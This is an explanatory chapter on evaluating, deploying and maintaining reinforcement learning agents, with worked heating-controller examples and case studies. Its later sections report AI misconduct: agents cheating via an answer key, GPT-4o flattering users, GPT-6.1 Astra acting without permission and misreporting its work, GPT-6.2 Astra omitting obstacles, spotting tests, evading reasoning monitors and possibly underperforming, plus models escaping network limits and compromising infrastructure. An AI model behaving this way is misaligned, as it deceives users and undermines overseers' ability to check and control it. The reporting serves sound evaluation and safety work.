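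## Testing a trained agent and deciding whether to deploy it

An agent that has mastered its final training task may still be unfit for use. According to Taylor, people have to judge this both when an agent trained in a simulator first acts in the real world and when an agent that has worked in a real test environment moves into everyday service. In each case, the team has five options.

| Option | Evidence it needs | Who should decide |
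|---|---|---|
| Deploy | The agent beat the existing controller in a real trial and had no serious failure in varied conditions | The project owner, with the consent of subject-matter experts and the people affected |
| Deploy with limits | Good results in known conditions, and a tested way to hand back control in others | The same people, plus whoever has to take over |
| Train more | Performance is still improving, and the faults shrink with training | Reinforcement learning specialists, within the owner's budget |
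| Redesign the task | The agent scores well but experts reject its behaviour, or the same fault appears with every seed | Subject-matter experts with the specialists |
| Abandon | The likely gain no longer covers the cost, or no affordable test could rule out a serious harm | The project owner |

In the survey by Retzlaff and colleagues, developers check the trained agent for glitches that arose during training, while domain experts judge whether its individual decisions and overall behaviour make sense. The survey is less clear about who makes the final decision, since one passage assigns it to domain experts and another to developers and project owners.

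In the hypothetical office, it seems sensible to let the owner decide whether the project is worth its cost, but to require the staff's consent before the agent controls their rooms.

### Measures the agent did not train on

Because of reward hacking, a high reward is weak evidence that an agent works well, so the team first tests it on measures not used in training. Suppose the heating agent averages −37 a day under its own reward, better than the old timer's −45. The team also checks complaints, the temperature of the coldest room at 08:00 and the number of times the boiler starts. If the agent starts the boiler 30 times a day and the timer starts it twice, the agent will eventually wear the boiler out, because its reward has no penalty for wear.

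The team should set a limit for each measure before it sees the results. Otherwise, 30 starts a day may come to look acceptable once the agent has done well on everything else.

A model can also score well by relying on a clue that won't be there once it is deployed. Retzlaff and colleagues mention an image classifier for detecting pneumonia in X-rays that had learned to recognise a hospital's marker instead. Such a classifier can pass a test on new images from the same hospitals. The heating agent might have learned that Mondays are cold, because they were in the winter it trained on. Testing it on other winters would expose this.

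### Rare and altered conditions

Failures that matter most are often too rare to appear in an ordinary test. If the agent fails with probability p each day, independently of other days, the chance of 300 days without a failure is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If an agent fails with probability p each day, independently of other days, the chance of no failure in 300 days is (1 − p)^300, which equals 5% when p is about 1%. A team that saw no failure in 300 days can therefore rule out failure rates above about 1% a day with 95% confidence. A rate of 1% is still possible, and it would mean an 84% chance of at least one failure in a 180-day heating season. Ruling out rates above 0.1% would take about 3,000 days without a failure.

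The calculation also assumes that the test days resemble the days when the agent will work. If only 10 of the 300 days were frosty, the same clean record is consistent with a failure rate of up to 26% on frosty days. A simulator can provide more frosty days, but someone has to check that its pipes freeze under the same conditions as real ones.

Other tests deliberately change the conditions. For the heating agent, the changes could include a thermometer stuck at 21 degrees, a clock that is an hour wrong after the change to summer time, and a week in which the office opens on Saturday. Retzlaff and colleagues would test a forestry robot in different environments, tell it to go to places it can't reach, and give it malformed data. They also warn that an agent trained to complete ten tasks in a row may start to fail after the tenth.

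Developers of language models test their models in much the same way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists a test with a broken search tool, tests of whether the model obeys restrictions and warnings, and a simulation of deployment based on traffic from the company's internal use of Codex, its coding tool.

### Policy summaries

Test scores show how often an agent fails but seldom why. A policy summary describes what the agent does in a form an expert can check, such as a list of rules, a short program, a paragraph or a graph of situations and actions. The hypothetical caretaker might read: "Below 5 degrees outside, heat from 05:30; otherwise, heat from 07:00." The caretaker knows that the north side of the building takes longer than that to warm up in a frost, and can say so without understanding a neural network.

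The form in which a policy is presented has to suit the reader. Retzlaff and colleagues recommend code for computer scientists but advise against it for experts without a technical background. Length is a harder problem, because an expert can evaluate ten blocks of code but will struggle to inspect a hundred, and a graph of a complex policy becomes just as hard to read. Many of these methods have only worked on toy examples, according to the survey, and few of them show how one version of an agent differs from another, which a team needs to know after retraining.

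A short summary also leaves things out. Suppose the caretaker's rule matches the agent's choice in 98% of cases. A season of 180 days has 17,280 decisions, so the rule is wrong for about 346 of them. These errors hardly matter if they are scattered, but if they all fall on the mornings after holidays, the caretaker has approved a rule that doesn't describe what the agent does on the days when the pipes are most likely to freeze. The team should therefore list the situations where the rule and the agent differ and show the expert those too. If the simple rule performs as well as the agent in every test, the team could deploy the rule instead.

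### Saliency maps

A saliency map marks the inputs that most affected a decision. For an agent that sees through a camera, the map highlights parts of the image. One common way to make one is to change each input slightly and measure how much the agent's output changes.

A map of the agent's attention can quickly reveal a shortcut. If the map for a forestry robot highlights the robot's own shadow whenever the robot stops, the developers know to check whether the shadow is causing the stops. But Retzlaff and colleagues recommend caution, because a map shows what the agent attends to but not how it uses that information. They also warn of confirmation bias. An engineer who expects outdoor temperature to matter, and sees it highlighted, may not check whether the agent heats more or less when the temperature falls.

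A map based on small changes can miss the reason for a decision. Suppose the heating agent switches to high whenever it is colder than 5 degrees outside. At −10 degrees, a change of one degree makes no difference, so the map gives outdoor temperature no weight, although the cold is the only reason the heating is on. At 5 degrees, the map would give outdoor temperature a large weight. The engineer can check with a large change, by setting the outdoor temperature to 15 degrees, keeping everything else the same and seeing whether the agent still heats. Maps are most useful for suggesting experiments like this.

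### Off-policy evaluation

Before the new policy controls anything, a team can estimate its results from records of the old one. This is called off-policy evaluation. The basic method, importance sampling, gives more weight to the recorded days that the new policy would have been more likely to produce. The weight of a day is

w = product over all steps of π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s)

where π_new(a|s) and π_old(a|s) are the probabilities that the new and old policies choose the recorded action a in the recorded state s. The estimate for the new policy is the average of w × G, where G is the day's return. If the new policy would choose an action twice as often as the old one did, each recorded case has to stand for two. Nobody needs to know how the building responds to heating, because its transition probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel out.

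The difficulty comes from multiplying so many ratios. If the new policy is 1.1 times as likely as the old one to take each of a day's 96 recorded actions, that day gets a weight of 1.1⁹⁶ ≈ 9,400. If it is 0.9 times as likely, the weight is about 0.00004.

Take three seasons of records, or 540 days. One day has a weight of 9,400 and a return of −40, and the other 539 days each have a weight of 1 and a return of −30. The plain average of w × G is −726, although no recorded day was worse than −40. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of days, and gives −39.5. That looks much more sensible, but a single day supplies 95% of the weight. The effective sample size,

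n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

comes to 1.1. The team has 540 days of records and roughly one day of evidence about the new policy.

A new policy that always makes the same choice in the same state has a related problem, since a recorded day counts only if all 96 of its actions match. If the two policies agree at 95% of steps, independently, all 96 match on 0.95⁹⁶ ≈ 0.7% of days, or about four of the 540. Making fewer decisions per day helps a great deal. With one decision an hour, a constant ratio of 1.1 per decision gives a day a weight of only 9.8.

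Weighting the old timer's records provides no evidence about actions missing from them, such as the 05:00 start. A team can fit a model of the building to the records and run the new policy in the model. This avoids the enormous weights, but the estimate then depends on the model's accuracy. Some methods use importance weights to correct the model's errors.

For a human controller, someone also has to estimate π_old, because caretakers and doctors don't record the probability of each action they took. The estimate works only if the records contain the reasons for their decisions.

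### Vasopressin in septic shock

Doctors often act on information that is missing from the records, and researchers may not try random treatments on patients to fill the gaps. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman et al., 2019) advises readers of studies based on such records to ask whether the program had access to the variables that influenced the doctors, how much of the data is relevant to the new policy, and whether the policy will behave as intended on future patients.

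In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a program to decide when to give vasopressin to patients with septic shock, a condition in which an infection makes blood pressure fall dangerously. Doctors raise the pressure with norepinephrine and may add vasopressin as a second drug, but they have little firm guidance on when to add it. The program was trained on the records of 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals. For each hour after the shock began, up to 120 hours, it decided whether to start vasopressin. The reward combined survival in hospital with changes in blood pressure, blood lactate, norepinephrine dose and a score for organ failure, each multiplied by a weight that the researchers chose.

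The researchers then tested the rule on 628 other patients from the same hospitals and 10,217 from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States. In the outside hospitals, the rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of patients, compared with 31% for doctors. It would also have started the drug earlier, at a median of 4 hours into shock instead of 5, although in one of the three outside databases it would have started an hour later than the doctors. These medians describe different groups of patients, because the rule would have treated many patients who never received the drug from their doctors.

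The rule's expected reward, estimated with weighted importance sampling, was 31 points higher than the doctors', with a 95% interval from 15 to 52. Reward points mean little to doctors, so the researchers also compared deaths. After adjustment for other recorded factors, the odds of dying in hospital were 0.81 times as high for patients whose treatment matched the rule as for those whose treatment differed. If 40% of the patients with differing treatment died, that ratio would mean that about 35% of those with matching treatment died.

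On Gottesman's first question, the program's data included 14 measurements that changed from hour to hour, along with facts such as age and earlier illnesses. The data didn't include the source of the infection, the microbe that caused it, or how soon doctors dealt with the source. Doctors may also have had reasons for their choices that the data didn't capture. For example, if they withheld a second drug from patients who had chosen comfort care, those patients' treatment would count as departing from the rule, and their deaths would make the rule look good.

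Kalimouttou and colleagues planned several checks for such bias. They calculated how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain the result, and added hospital features to the analysis. They also repeated the analysis with an outcome that vasopressin can't plausibly affect: whether a death fell in an odd or an even time block. An apparent effect on that outcome would have revealed a fault in the method. These checks can catch some hidden biases but can't rule out all of them.

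The rule would have given vasopressin to 8,884 of the outside patients, while doctors gave it to 3,186, so at least 5,698 patients never received a drug that the rule recommended for them. Evidence about how it would have affected them has to come from patients who did receive it, but doctors started it in sicker people. The median organ-failure score was 9 when doctors started the drug, compared with 7 when the rule would have started it.

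Nobody had treated a patient by the rule, so the third question was open. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review of the study for intensive-care doctors, notes that earlier randomised trials of vasopressin in sepsis had found no significant reduction in deaths. Those trials can't refute the rule because they didn't test it, but they are a reason to doubt a large benefit. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, critical-care doctor Natalie Achamallah says the study doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. SCCM's *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, which discusses a later observational study, argues that outcomes depend more on how severe the shock is than on any time limit.

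The evidence justifies a trial but is too weak on its own to justify changing treatment. According to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*, the researchers plan to use the model in real clinical settings before expanding nationally. Doctors would learn far more from a randomised comparison at that stage than from another database.

### A trial beside the existing controller

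A trial can begin without any risk to the building if the old heating timer stays in control while the agent receives the live readings and records what it would have done. This exposes broken data connections and decisions the caretaker finds absurd. It can't show the consequences of the agent's choices, because the rooms are responding to the timer.

Next, the agent makes decisions that the caretaker approves, and then it controls one floor within fixed limits. A simple program could return control to the timer whenever a room falls below 17 degrees. Retzlaff and colleagues describe this kind of program, called a shield. They also suggest estimating the agent's uncertainty, which can reveal blind spots that the team should test. The team has to test the shield too, by simulating a cold room and checking that the timer takes over.

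Only the last stage compares the two controllers fairly. An annual saving of €6,000 is about €33 per heating day. If daily costs vary with a standard deviation of €100, mostly because of the weather, the rule of thumb used earlier for seeds gives 16 × 3² = 144 days on each controller for an 80% chance of detecting the saving. The total of 288 days is more than one and a half heating seasons. Adjusting each day's cost for the outdoor temperature might halve the standard deviation, which would reduce the trial to 36 days on each controller.

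Switching controllers every day would mix up the results, because the walls hold heat from the day before and one controller would benefit from fuel the other had burned. Switching weekly, in random order, and leaving out the first day after each switch avoids most of this, but the trial has to run longer because days in the same week resemble one another. The team should also agree beforehand on what would end the trial early, such as one frozen pipe or three mornings below 17 degrees.

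### Counting attempts that cheat

Every test so far needs someone to decide what counts as success. Suppose an agent attempts 100 programming tasks, solving 45 properly, passing another 15 by finding the answer key and failing 40. Its success rate is 45% if cheating counts as failure, 53% (45 out of 85) if the team discards the attempts in which it cheated, and 60% if anything that passes the tests counts. If the agent must succeed at least half the time to be deployed, it fails under the first rule and passes under the other two.

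In June 2026, METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, had to decide how to count one model's cheating. METR estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It calls this the model's time horizon. METR's estimate for the same behaviour was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the cheating.

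Which figure is useful depends on the decision. Someone who wants to give the model real work should count cheating as failure, because a copied answer is no use on a new problem. Someone worried about what the model could do with a forbidden shortcut should report those attempts separately, because a single number can't show both how often the model solves the task and how often it cheats.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

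On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April, the company had noticed a problem, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported at the time that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

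The company explained the decision in unusual detail in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Before a release, it checks four kinds of evidence:

- automatic tests of skills such as mathematics and programming, and of personality and general usefulness;
- conversations with experienced testers, informally known as "vibe checks";
- safety tests, which could block a launch but mostly covered harm by malicious users;
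- an A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new model and the company compares their ratings, preferences and usage.

OpenAI's automatic tests of the update looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the deployment tests measured sycophancy, though people at the company had been discussing the risk for a while. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of a few people's impressions. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

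The A/B test that the model passed was less independent than it appeared, because it looked at users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added an extra reward based on those same ratings. Only the testers' impressions gave evidence of the fault, and the review gave them the least weight.

The cause of the failure is uncertain. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked helpful alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. It published no measurements to support this. An article in Fortune (2025) reports another possible cause. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the model's hidden instructions before and after the withdrawal and to have found changes that could have encouraged flattery. Both could have contributed.

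Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, told Fortune that the company's specification of desired behaviour has a section against sycophancy. However, the company's tests didn't cover it. OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback (quoted in Willison, 2025). A flattering answer gets a thumbs-up immediately, but the harm from bad advice may take weeks to appear, so an A/B test would have needed to follow users for longer to detect that harm.

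OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to try some updates with volunteers first, and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when the A/B results look good.

### GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026

Seventeen months later, OpenAI did hold back a model for its behaviour. On 28 September 2026 it said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and Codex in October. The model was meant to finish long, difficult tasks with little human help.

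Tests of GPT-6.1 Astra found two kinds of fault, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The model sometimes carried on without asking for permission and used external tools when that was unsafe. It also gave false accounts of what it had and hadn't done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

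GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor in one respect, because it gave up less easily on hard tasks. Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within bounds. An agent that keeps trying after its permitted methods have failed will try forbidden ones unless something else stops it. A test that measures only completed tasks would therefore have favoured this model. An inaccurate report is especially serious when an agent works alone, because its user relies on the report to discover what else went wrong.

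Outsiders can't judge how close the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra was. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which the Wall Street Journal didn't identify. OpenAI was also under pressure. On 20 September, a different model had got around its network restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI had then suspended training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The decision fits the 2025 promise to block launches over behaviour, but the circumstances might have led to the same result without that promise.

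OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had by then resumed training its most capable models, after cutting off their access to the internet. Only a small, separately approved group was to get the version that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests.

OpenAI hadn't clearly solved the reporting problem in the new model. According to the system card, as quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing its work. The press reports gave no scores for GPT-6.1, so they don't show how much OpenAI improved the model between the two decisions.

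The tests may also be getting less reliable. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being evaluated, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. If a model behaves more carefully when it recognises a test, good results overstate how carefully it will behave in use. On some tests of biological knowledge, OpenAI's own evaluations found little progress since GPT-6 Astra, while one outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. thezvi suspects that the model held back on some of these tests, but differences between the tests could also explain the disagreement. Either way, OpenAI's evaluations alone would have given a lower estimate of what the model can do.

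## Why the stages repeat

A team that decides to train an agent longer or redesign its task is revisiting an earlier decision. Retzlaff and colleagues call their four phases "sequential but cyclical", and in their diagram the return paths centre on evaluation, where people find out what is wrong with the agent. Teams go back for three main reasons. A faulty specification often shows only in the trained agent's behaviour, the best choice at one stage depends on choices at the others, and deployment changes the conditions the team designed for. In the hypothetical heating example, the team goes back once for each reason.

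### Faults that only behaviour reveals

The heating team first trains its agent with a weight of 1 on discomfort, so the best policy is to leave the heating off. The tests then show cold rooms on every frosty morning, and the engineer doubles the weight. The day without heating (day B) now scores −60 instead of −30, and the late start that the operator prefers (day C) scores −37 instead of −31, so the best policy now heats the building.

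Scoring day B by hand would have exposed the fault before training, but only if somebody had thought of a day without heating. A day of 96 decisions, each with three possible settings, has 3⁹⁶ ≈ 6 × 10⁴⁵ possible action sequences, and a designer pictures only a handful. Training tries far more, and a better learner is more likely to find a sequence the designer overlooked. Taylor mentions a simulated bicycle that rode in circles, and treats high reward with unwanted behaviour as a reason to reconsider the whole problem definition.

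The fault can also lie in what the environment lets agents do. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company temporarily shut down the container service it used for training, then restored it with significant new restrictions. The computing used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted their work to the new environment.

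### Choices that depend on one another

After the engineer doubles the weight, the heating agent's reward rises for a while and then collapses. If the agent learns with REINFORCE, its updates are proportional to the return. A day without heating now has a return of −60 instead of −30, so the same learning rate produces an update twice as large.

Halving the learning rate would correct the updates for that kind of day but not for the others. The return for day C has only gone from −31 to −37, and the warm, expensive day A still returns −40 because it has no discomfort to count. At half the old rate, the agent would learn from those days more slowly than before. The engineer therefore has to search for a new rate. This table gives invented results, as the share of mornings on which every room is warm:

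| | Old learning rate | Retuned learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Weight 1 | 60% | 55% |
| Weight 2 | 40% | 95% |

From the top left, changing only the reward weight or only the learning rate makes the agent worse, so a team that tested the new weight at the old learning rate would reject the better reward. Park and colleagues found the same problem in simulated robots, where escaping a poor design sometimes took four simultaneous changes. Booth and colleagues found that a reward's rank under one discount factor barely predicted its rank under another.

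The team can't use the old and new learning curves to compare the agents either, because an identical day C scores −31 on one and −37 on the other. It has to use measures that did not change, such as room temperatures and gas used.

### What deployment changes

The retuned agent passes its simulated tests, and the team begins a trial in the building. In January, the temperature then falls to −12 degrees on some mornings, but the coldest morning in the simulator was −5.

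Suppose full heating adds 4 degrees an hour, and the building loses 0.1 degrees an hour for every degree it is warmer than the outside air. Warming the rooms from 16 to 20 degrees then takes about 2.4 hours when it is −5 outside and about four hours when it is −12. At −12, the agent still starts heating at 05:30, as it learned to do, and the rooms are below 19 degrees at 08:00.

The team adds colder weather to the simulator, corrects its heat losses with the January readings and retrains the agent. It then reruns all the tests, including the mild days that the earlier version passed, because retraining can change behaviour there too. The team also has to recheck the reward. Suppose that on a frosty day an early start uses 45 units of energy and causes no discomfort, while a late start uses 35 and causes 6 units of discomfort. With a discomfort weight of 2, the early start scores higher, at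 −45 against −47. At the original weight of 1, the late start would have scored higher, at −41 against −45, so correcting the simulator alone would not have warmed the rooms.

Other changes come from the people in the building and from the agent itself. Staff who find their offices warm at 08:00 may begin to arrive at 07:00. An operator who used to worry about gas use may start to worry about complaints. The new records cover only the start times the agent has used, so they provide no direct evidence about the others, even if one of those has become better.

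### Finding the stage at fault

Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, points out that a badly specified reward can cause both unexpected behaviour and inefficient learning, which looks very much like the result of a badly tuned algorithm.

The team can separate many of these cases by taking a trajectory that people prefer to the agent's own and scoring both with the current reward. If the preferred trajectory scores lower, the reward is wrong. This happened in the heating agent's first return, when the preferred day scored −31 and the agent's day −30. If the preferred trajectory scores higher, the reward ranks the two correctly and the agent failed to find or keep the better behaviour, as in the second return, when the preferred day scored −37 and the collapsed policy's cold days scored −60.

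| Symptom | Likely stage at fault | Cheap test | Work to redo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward is high but people reject the behaviour | Reward | Score a preferred trajectory and the agent's own | Reward, tuning, training, tests |
| Reward levels off at a similar height for every seed | Observations or actions | Add the suspected missing reading in the simulator | Task definition and everything after it |
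| Reward levels off at different heights for different seeds | Exploration | Run a few seeds with more exploration or one demonstration | Tuning, training, tests |
| Reward rises and then collapses | Learning rate, or a recent change in reward size | Halve the learning rate for three seeds | Tuning, training, tests |
| Reward never leaves its starting level | Task too hard, or reward too rare | Start episodes close to the goal | Order of tasks or demonstrations, then training and tests |
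| The agent does well in the simulator and badly in the building | Simulator | Replay a recorded day's actions and compare temperatures | Simulator, training, tests, and a check of reward and settings |
| Results are good on average but poor in one situation | Range of training conditions | Count the training episodes that contained the situation | Training conditions, training, tests |
| Results get worse months after launch | Sensors, or a changed environment | Check the readings with a second thermometer | Repair the sensor, or retrain and retest |
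| Test scores rise with each version but trial results don't | Testing | Score an old and a new version on unused test data | New test set, and any choice that relied on the old one |

The tests only narrow down the possible causes. For example, if halving the learning rate fixes a collapse, the underlying cause may still be needlessly large reward values.

### OpenAI Five's ten months of changes

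OpenAI Five, a program that learned the team video game Dota 2 by playing against itself, went through this loop without restarting its training. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a single training run from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019. On 13 April 2019, the program beat the reigning world champions, Team OG, by two games to none.

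During those ten months, the developers kept improving the agent's observations and network. They also added parts of the game they had initially left out, and had to adapt the agent whenever Valve, the game's publisher, changed the rules. Retraining from scratch after each major change, roughly every two weeks, would have cost too much. Instead, they used a procedure they called surgery to convert the old network into one that fitted the new design and played equally well.

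Adding an observation shows how this works. Suppose a layer of the network multiplies its inputs x by weights W. The developers append the new inputs x_new and give them weights of zero:

[W 0] · [x, x_new] = Wx

If the weights on new inputs start at zero, the agent's output is the same as before, so it loses no skill. Further training moves those weights away from zero if the inputs are useful. The heating team could add a window sensor this way without making the agent relearn how to warm the building.

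Other changes didn't allow an exact match. In August 2018, the developers doubled the size of the network's memory layer, which raised the number of parameters from about 44 million to 157 million. With weights of zero, the new memory units would all have stayed identical, so the developers gave them small random weights. They made these weights as large as they could without noticeably weakening the agent.

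New actions needed more care. A script had controlled "buyback", which lets a player pay to bring a dead hero back into the game immediately. When the developers first handed this decision to the agent, it chose worse than the script, and the rest of its strategy began to adapt to games in which both teams misused buyback. The developers went back and let the agent control buyback in a growing share of practice games, from 0% to 100%, slowing the increase whenever the agent's skill fell.

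These methods let the agent move to a new version of Dota 2 eight days before it met the champions. They worked badly for removals, so the developers left some obsolete inputs in the network and fixed them at constant values. A project doesn't have to repeat every stage equally often. Team members wrote the reward at the start from their knowledge of the game and made only minor adjustments to it during the run.

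After the match, OpenAI trained a second agent, called Rerun, from random weights in the final environment. Training took two months and about a fifth of the computing used for OpenAI Five, and Rerun won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. The developers stopped training while Rerun was still improving.

Berner and colleagues calculate that twenty restarts of two months each would have taken 40 months instead of ten, though they concede that they would have made fewer changes if they had had to restart each time. Surgery therefore saved a lot of time while the task was still changing, but it left the agent weaker than one trained from scratch. Rerun doesn't show why, because it avoided the surgeries, the outdated versions of the game and most of the experiments with settings all at once, and was a single run. The developers had also learned from the first run which environment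 and settings to use for Rerun.

Rerun showed that some of the earlier changes were unnecessary. The developers had gradually extended the original agent's horizon, the game time over which it counts future rewards, from 60 to 840 seconds. Rerun surpassed the original agent with a horizon of 360 seconds.

### Maintaining a deployed agent

In 2023, Taylor considered the open questions about maintenance less well defined than those about earlier stages, because there were few deployed systems to learn from. One of his questions is how a company without its own specialists can maintain such a system.

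Drift is a gradual change in the environment or in the data that describe it, and the right response depends on which has changed. If the owner of the hypothetical building replaces all the windows, the same heating produces different temperatures. Taylor suggests that a large change of this kind may justify training from scratch. But if a thermometer slowly starts to read too high, the building itself has not changed. Replacing the thermometer is cheaper than retraining, which would fit the agent to a faulty instrument.

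When the goal changes, the reward has to change too, and the consequences are easy to miss. Suppose the price of gas doubles and the engineer doubles the energy term to match. The reward becomes −2 × energy − 2 × discomfort, which ranks all days the same way as −energy − discomfort. The weight on discomfort relative to energy is back at 1, so the best policy once again leaves the heating off. The owner may want to save gas at the new price, but nobody has asked the staff whether they accept cold rooms.

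According to Retzlaff and colleagues, the developers decide whether a deployed agent continues to learn, keeps a fixed policy, or retrains when the environment changes. With a fixed policy, the building runs on the version that passed the tests. An agent that continues to learn adapts sooner, but each update produces an untested policy, and the agent experiments in occupied rooms.

The agent can also forget what it has learned. Suppose it uses the same estimate for mild and frosty mornings, and each mild morning moves that estimate 1% of the way towards a new value. After 300 mild mornings, only 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5% of what it learned from the frosty ones remains.

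For the heating agent, the best compromise seems to be a fixed policy that runs the building while the team trains a copy on the new records. The copy takes over only after it passes the full set of tests. Continued learning makes more sense where mistakes do little harm and conditions change faster than anyone can retest the agent.

The team should agree in advance on what triggers a review:

- a fixed date, such as the first of September;
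- a known change to the building, the tariff or the working hours;
- readings outside the range the agent trained on;
- a rise in cold mornings, complaints or gas use.

The last trigger needs a threshold, because some cold mornings occur by chance. Suppose the agent normally leaves a room cold on 5% of working days. An alarm set at three cold mornings in 20 working days would go off by chance in about 8% of such periods. In a heating season with six periods, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 38%. An alarm set at four would go off by chance in 1.6% of periods. If the true rate rose to 20%, this stricter alarm would detect the change within one period 59% of the time and within two periods 83% of the time. After an alarm, someone should work through the diagnostic table, because a broken thermometer and a changed building can trigger the same alarm.

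### What repetition costs

Suppose the heating team's first pass took 44 days: 20 for the simulator, 5 for the reward, 7 for tuning, 2 for training and 10 for tests. Correcting the weight takes a day, the collapsed training run takes 2, and new tuning, training and tests take 19. The cold January adds another 20 days: 8 for the simulator, 2 for training and 10 for tests. The total is 86 days, nearly twice the original plan. Scoring days by hand for an afternoon at the beginning would have saved 22 days of work.

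Repeated testing also makes the tests less reliable. Suppose the team revises an agent ten times without lowering its failure rate of 1% a day, and tests each version on 300 new days. The chance that at least one version passes without a failure is about 40%, compared with 5% for a single test. If the team reuses the same 300 days instead, it starts to fix failures specific to those days. The team should therefore keep its test winters out of both revision and tuning, and report how many versions came before the one that passed. Further rounds of revision are not always worthwhile. On most of the robot-arm tasks in one BIRD experiment, writing 16 rewards at once worked as well as revising them.

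Records also become less reliable. Berner and colleagues admit that they set many details of OpenAI Five, including some large ones, for historical reasons or after preliminary tests. Their list of changes omits surgeries they later reversed and small adjustments to the reward. They estimated the computing used from a simplified history instead of tracking every change and crash. The paper also gives two end dates for Rerun, 12 June and 12 July 2019, and only the second fits the stated length of two months.

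A simple log prevents most of this. For each change, including those that fail, the team records the date, the reason, the expected result and the actual result. It also saves the simulator, reward, settings and seeds under one version number, since a reward of −37 can't be interpreted without the weight that produced it. Once the design has settled, the team can train again from scratch to check whether the recorded version is enough to reproduce the agent.

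### How much of the loop language models run

Developing a language model involves the same loop of designing, training, testing and revising, and the models do a growing share of this work. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published measurements of that share.

OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. That figure measures running time, so an hour spent on a dead end counts as much as an hour spent finding a fault.

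Agents at OpenAI also succeeded more often in July than in January, but they still needed a lot of help. People intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged which tasks succeeded, and the results exclude tasks with uncertain outcomes.

Anthropic's figures from 17 September are shares of work instead of hours. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale behind them, developed by Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without a human in the loop. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction, and at AL4 it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

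Anthropic rated 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August, more than 90% at AL3 or above, and none at AL5. Mint gives the AL4 share in February as less than 1%, while The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives 1% in March. The two companies measure different things, so their figures don't show which has automated more.

People mostly keep the decisions at the two ends of the loop. At OpenAI, people set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. High-level planning makes up a minimal share of the text that OpenAI's agents produce, but this is weak evidence that people do the planning, because a decision to abandon a project can fit in one sentence while its code runs to thousands of lines.

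People see only a small part of the agents' work. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its main internal platform. An automatic monitor screened more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked roughly 21,000, or about one in 47,000. A second system flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person.

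Both companies produced these measurements from internal records, so outsiders can do little to check them. METR (2026) reviewed earlier evidence from Anthropic in May and found that the company's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the size and framing of the staff survey used in the report, and objected that the report did not account for how much AI might speed up research before fully automating it.

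Anthropic has since promised more access, and plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations with access comparable to that of its own employees (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). METR may already have carried out one outside examination. According to a second-hand account by Globaia (2026), it studied Anthropic from the inside between August and October 2026, using internal data, scores for unreleased models and staff interviews, and put the pace of progress at about double. Such a study would check how fast the work is going, but not whether Claude really leads 26% of it.
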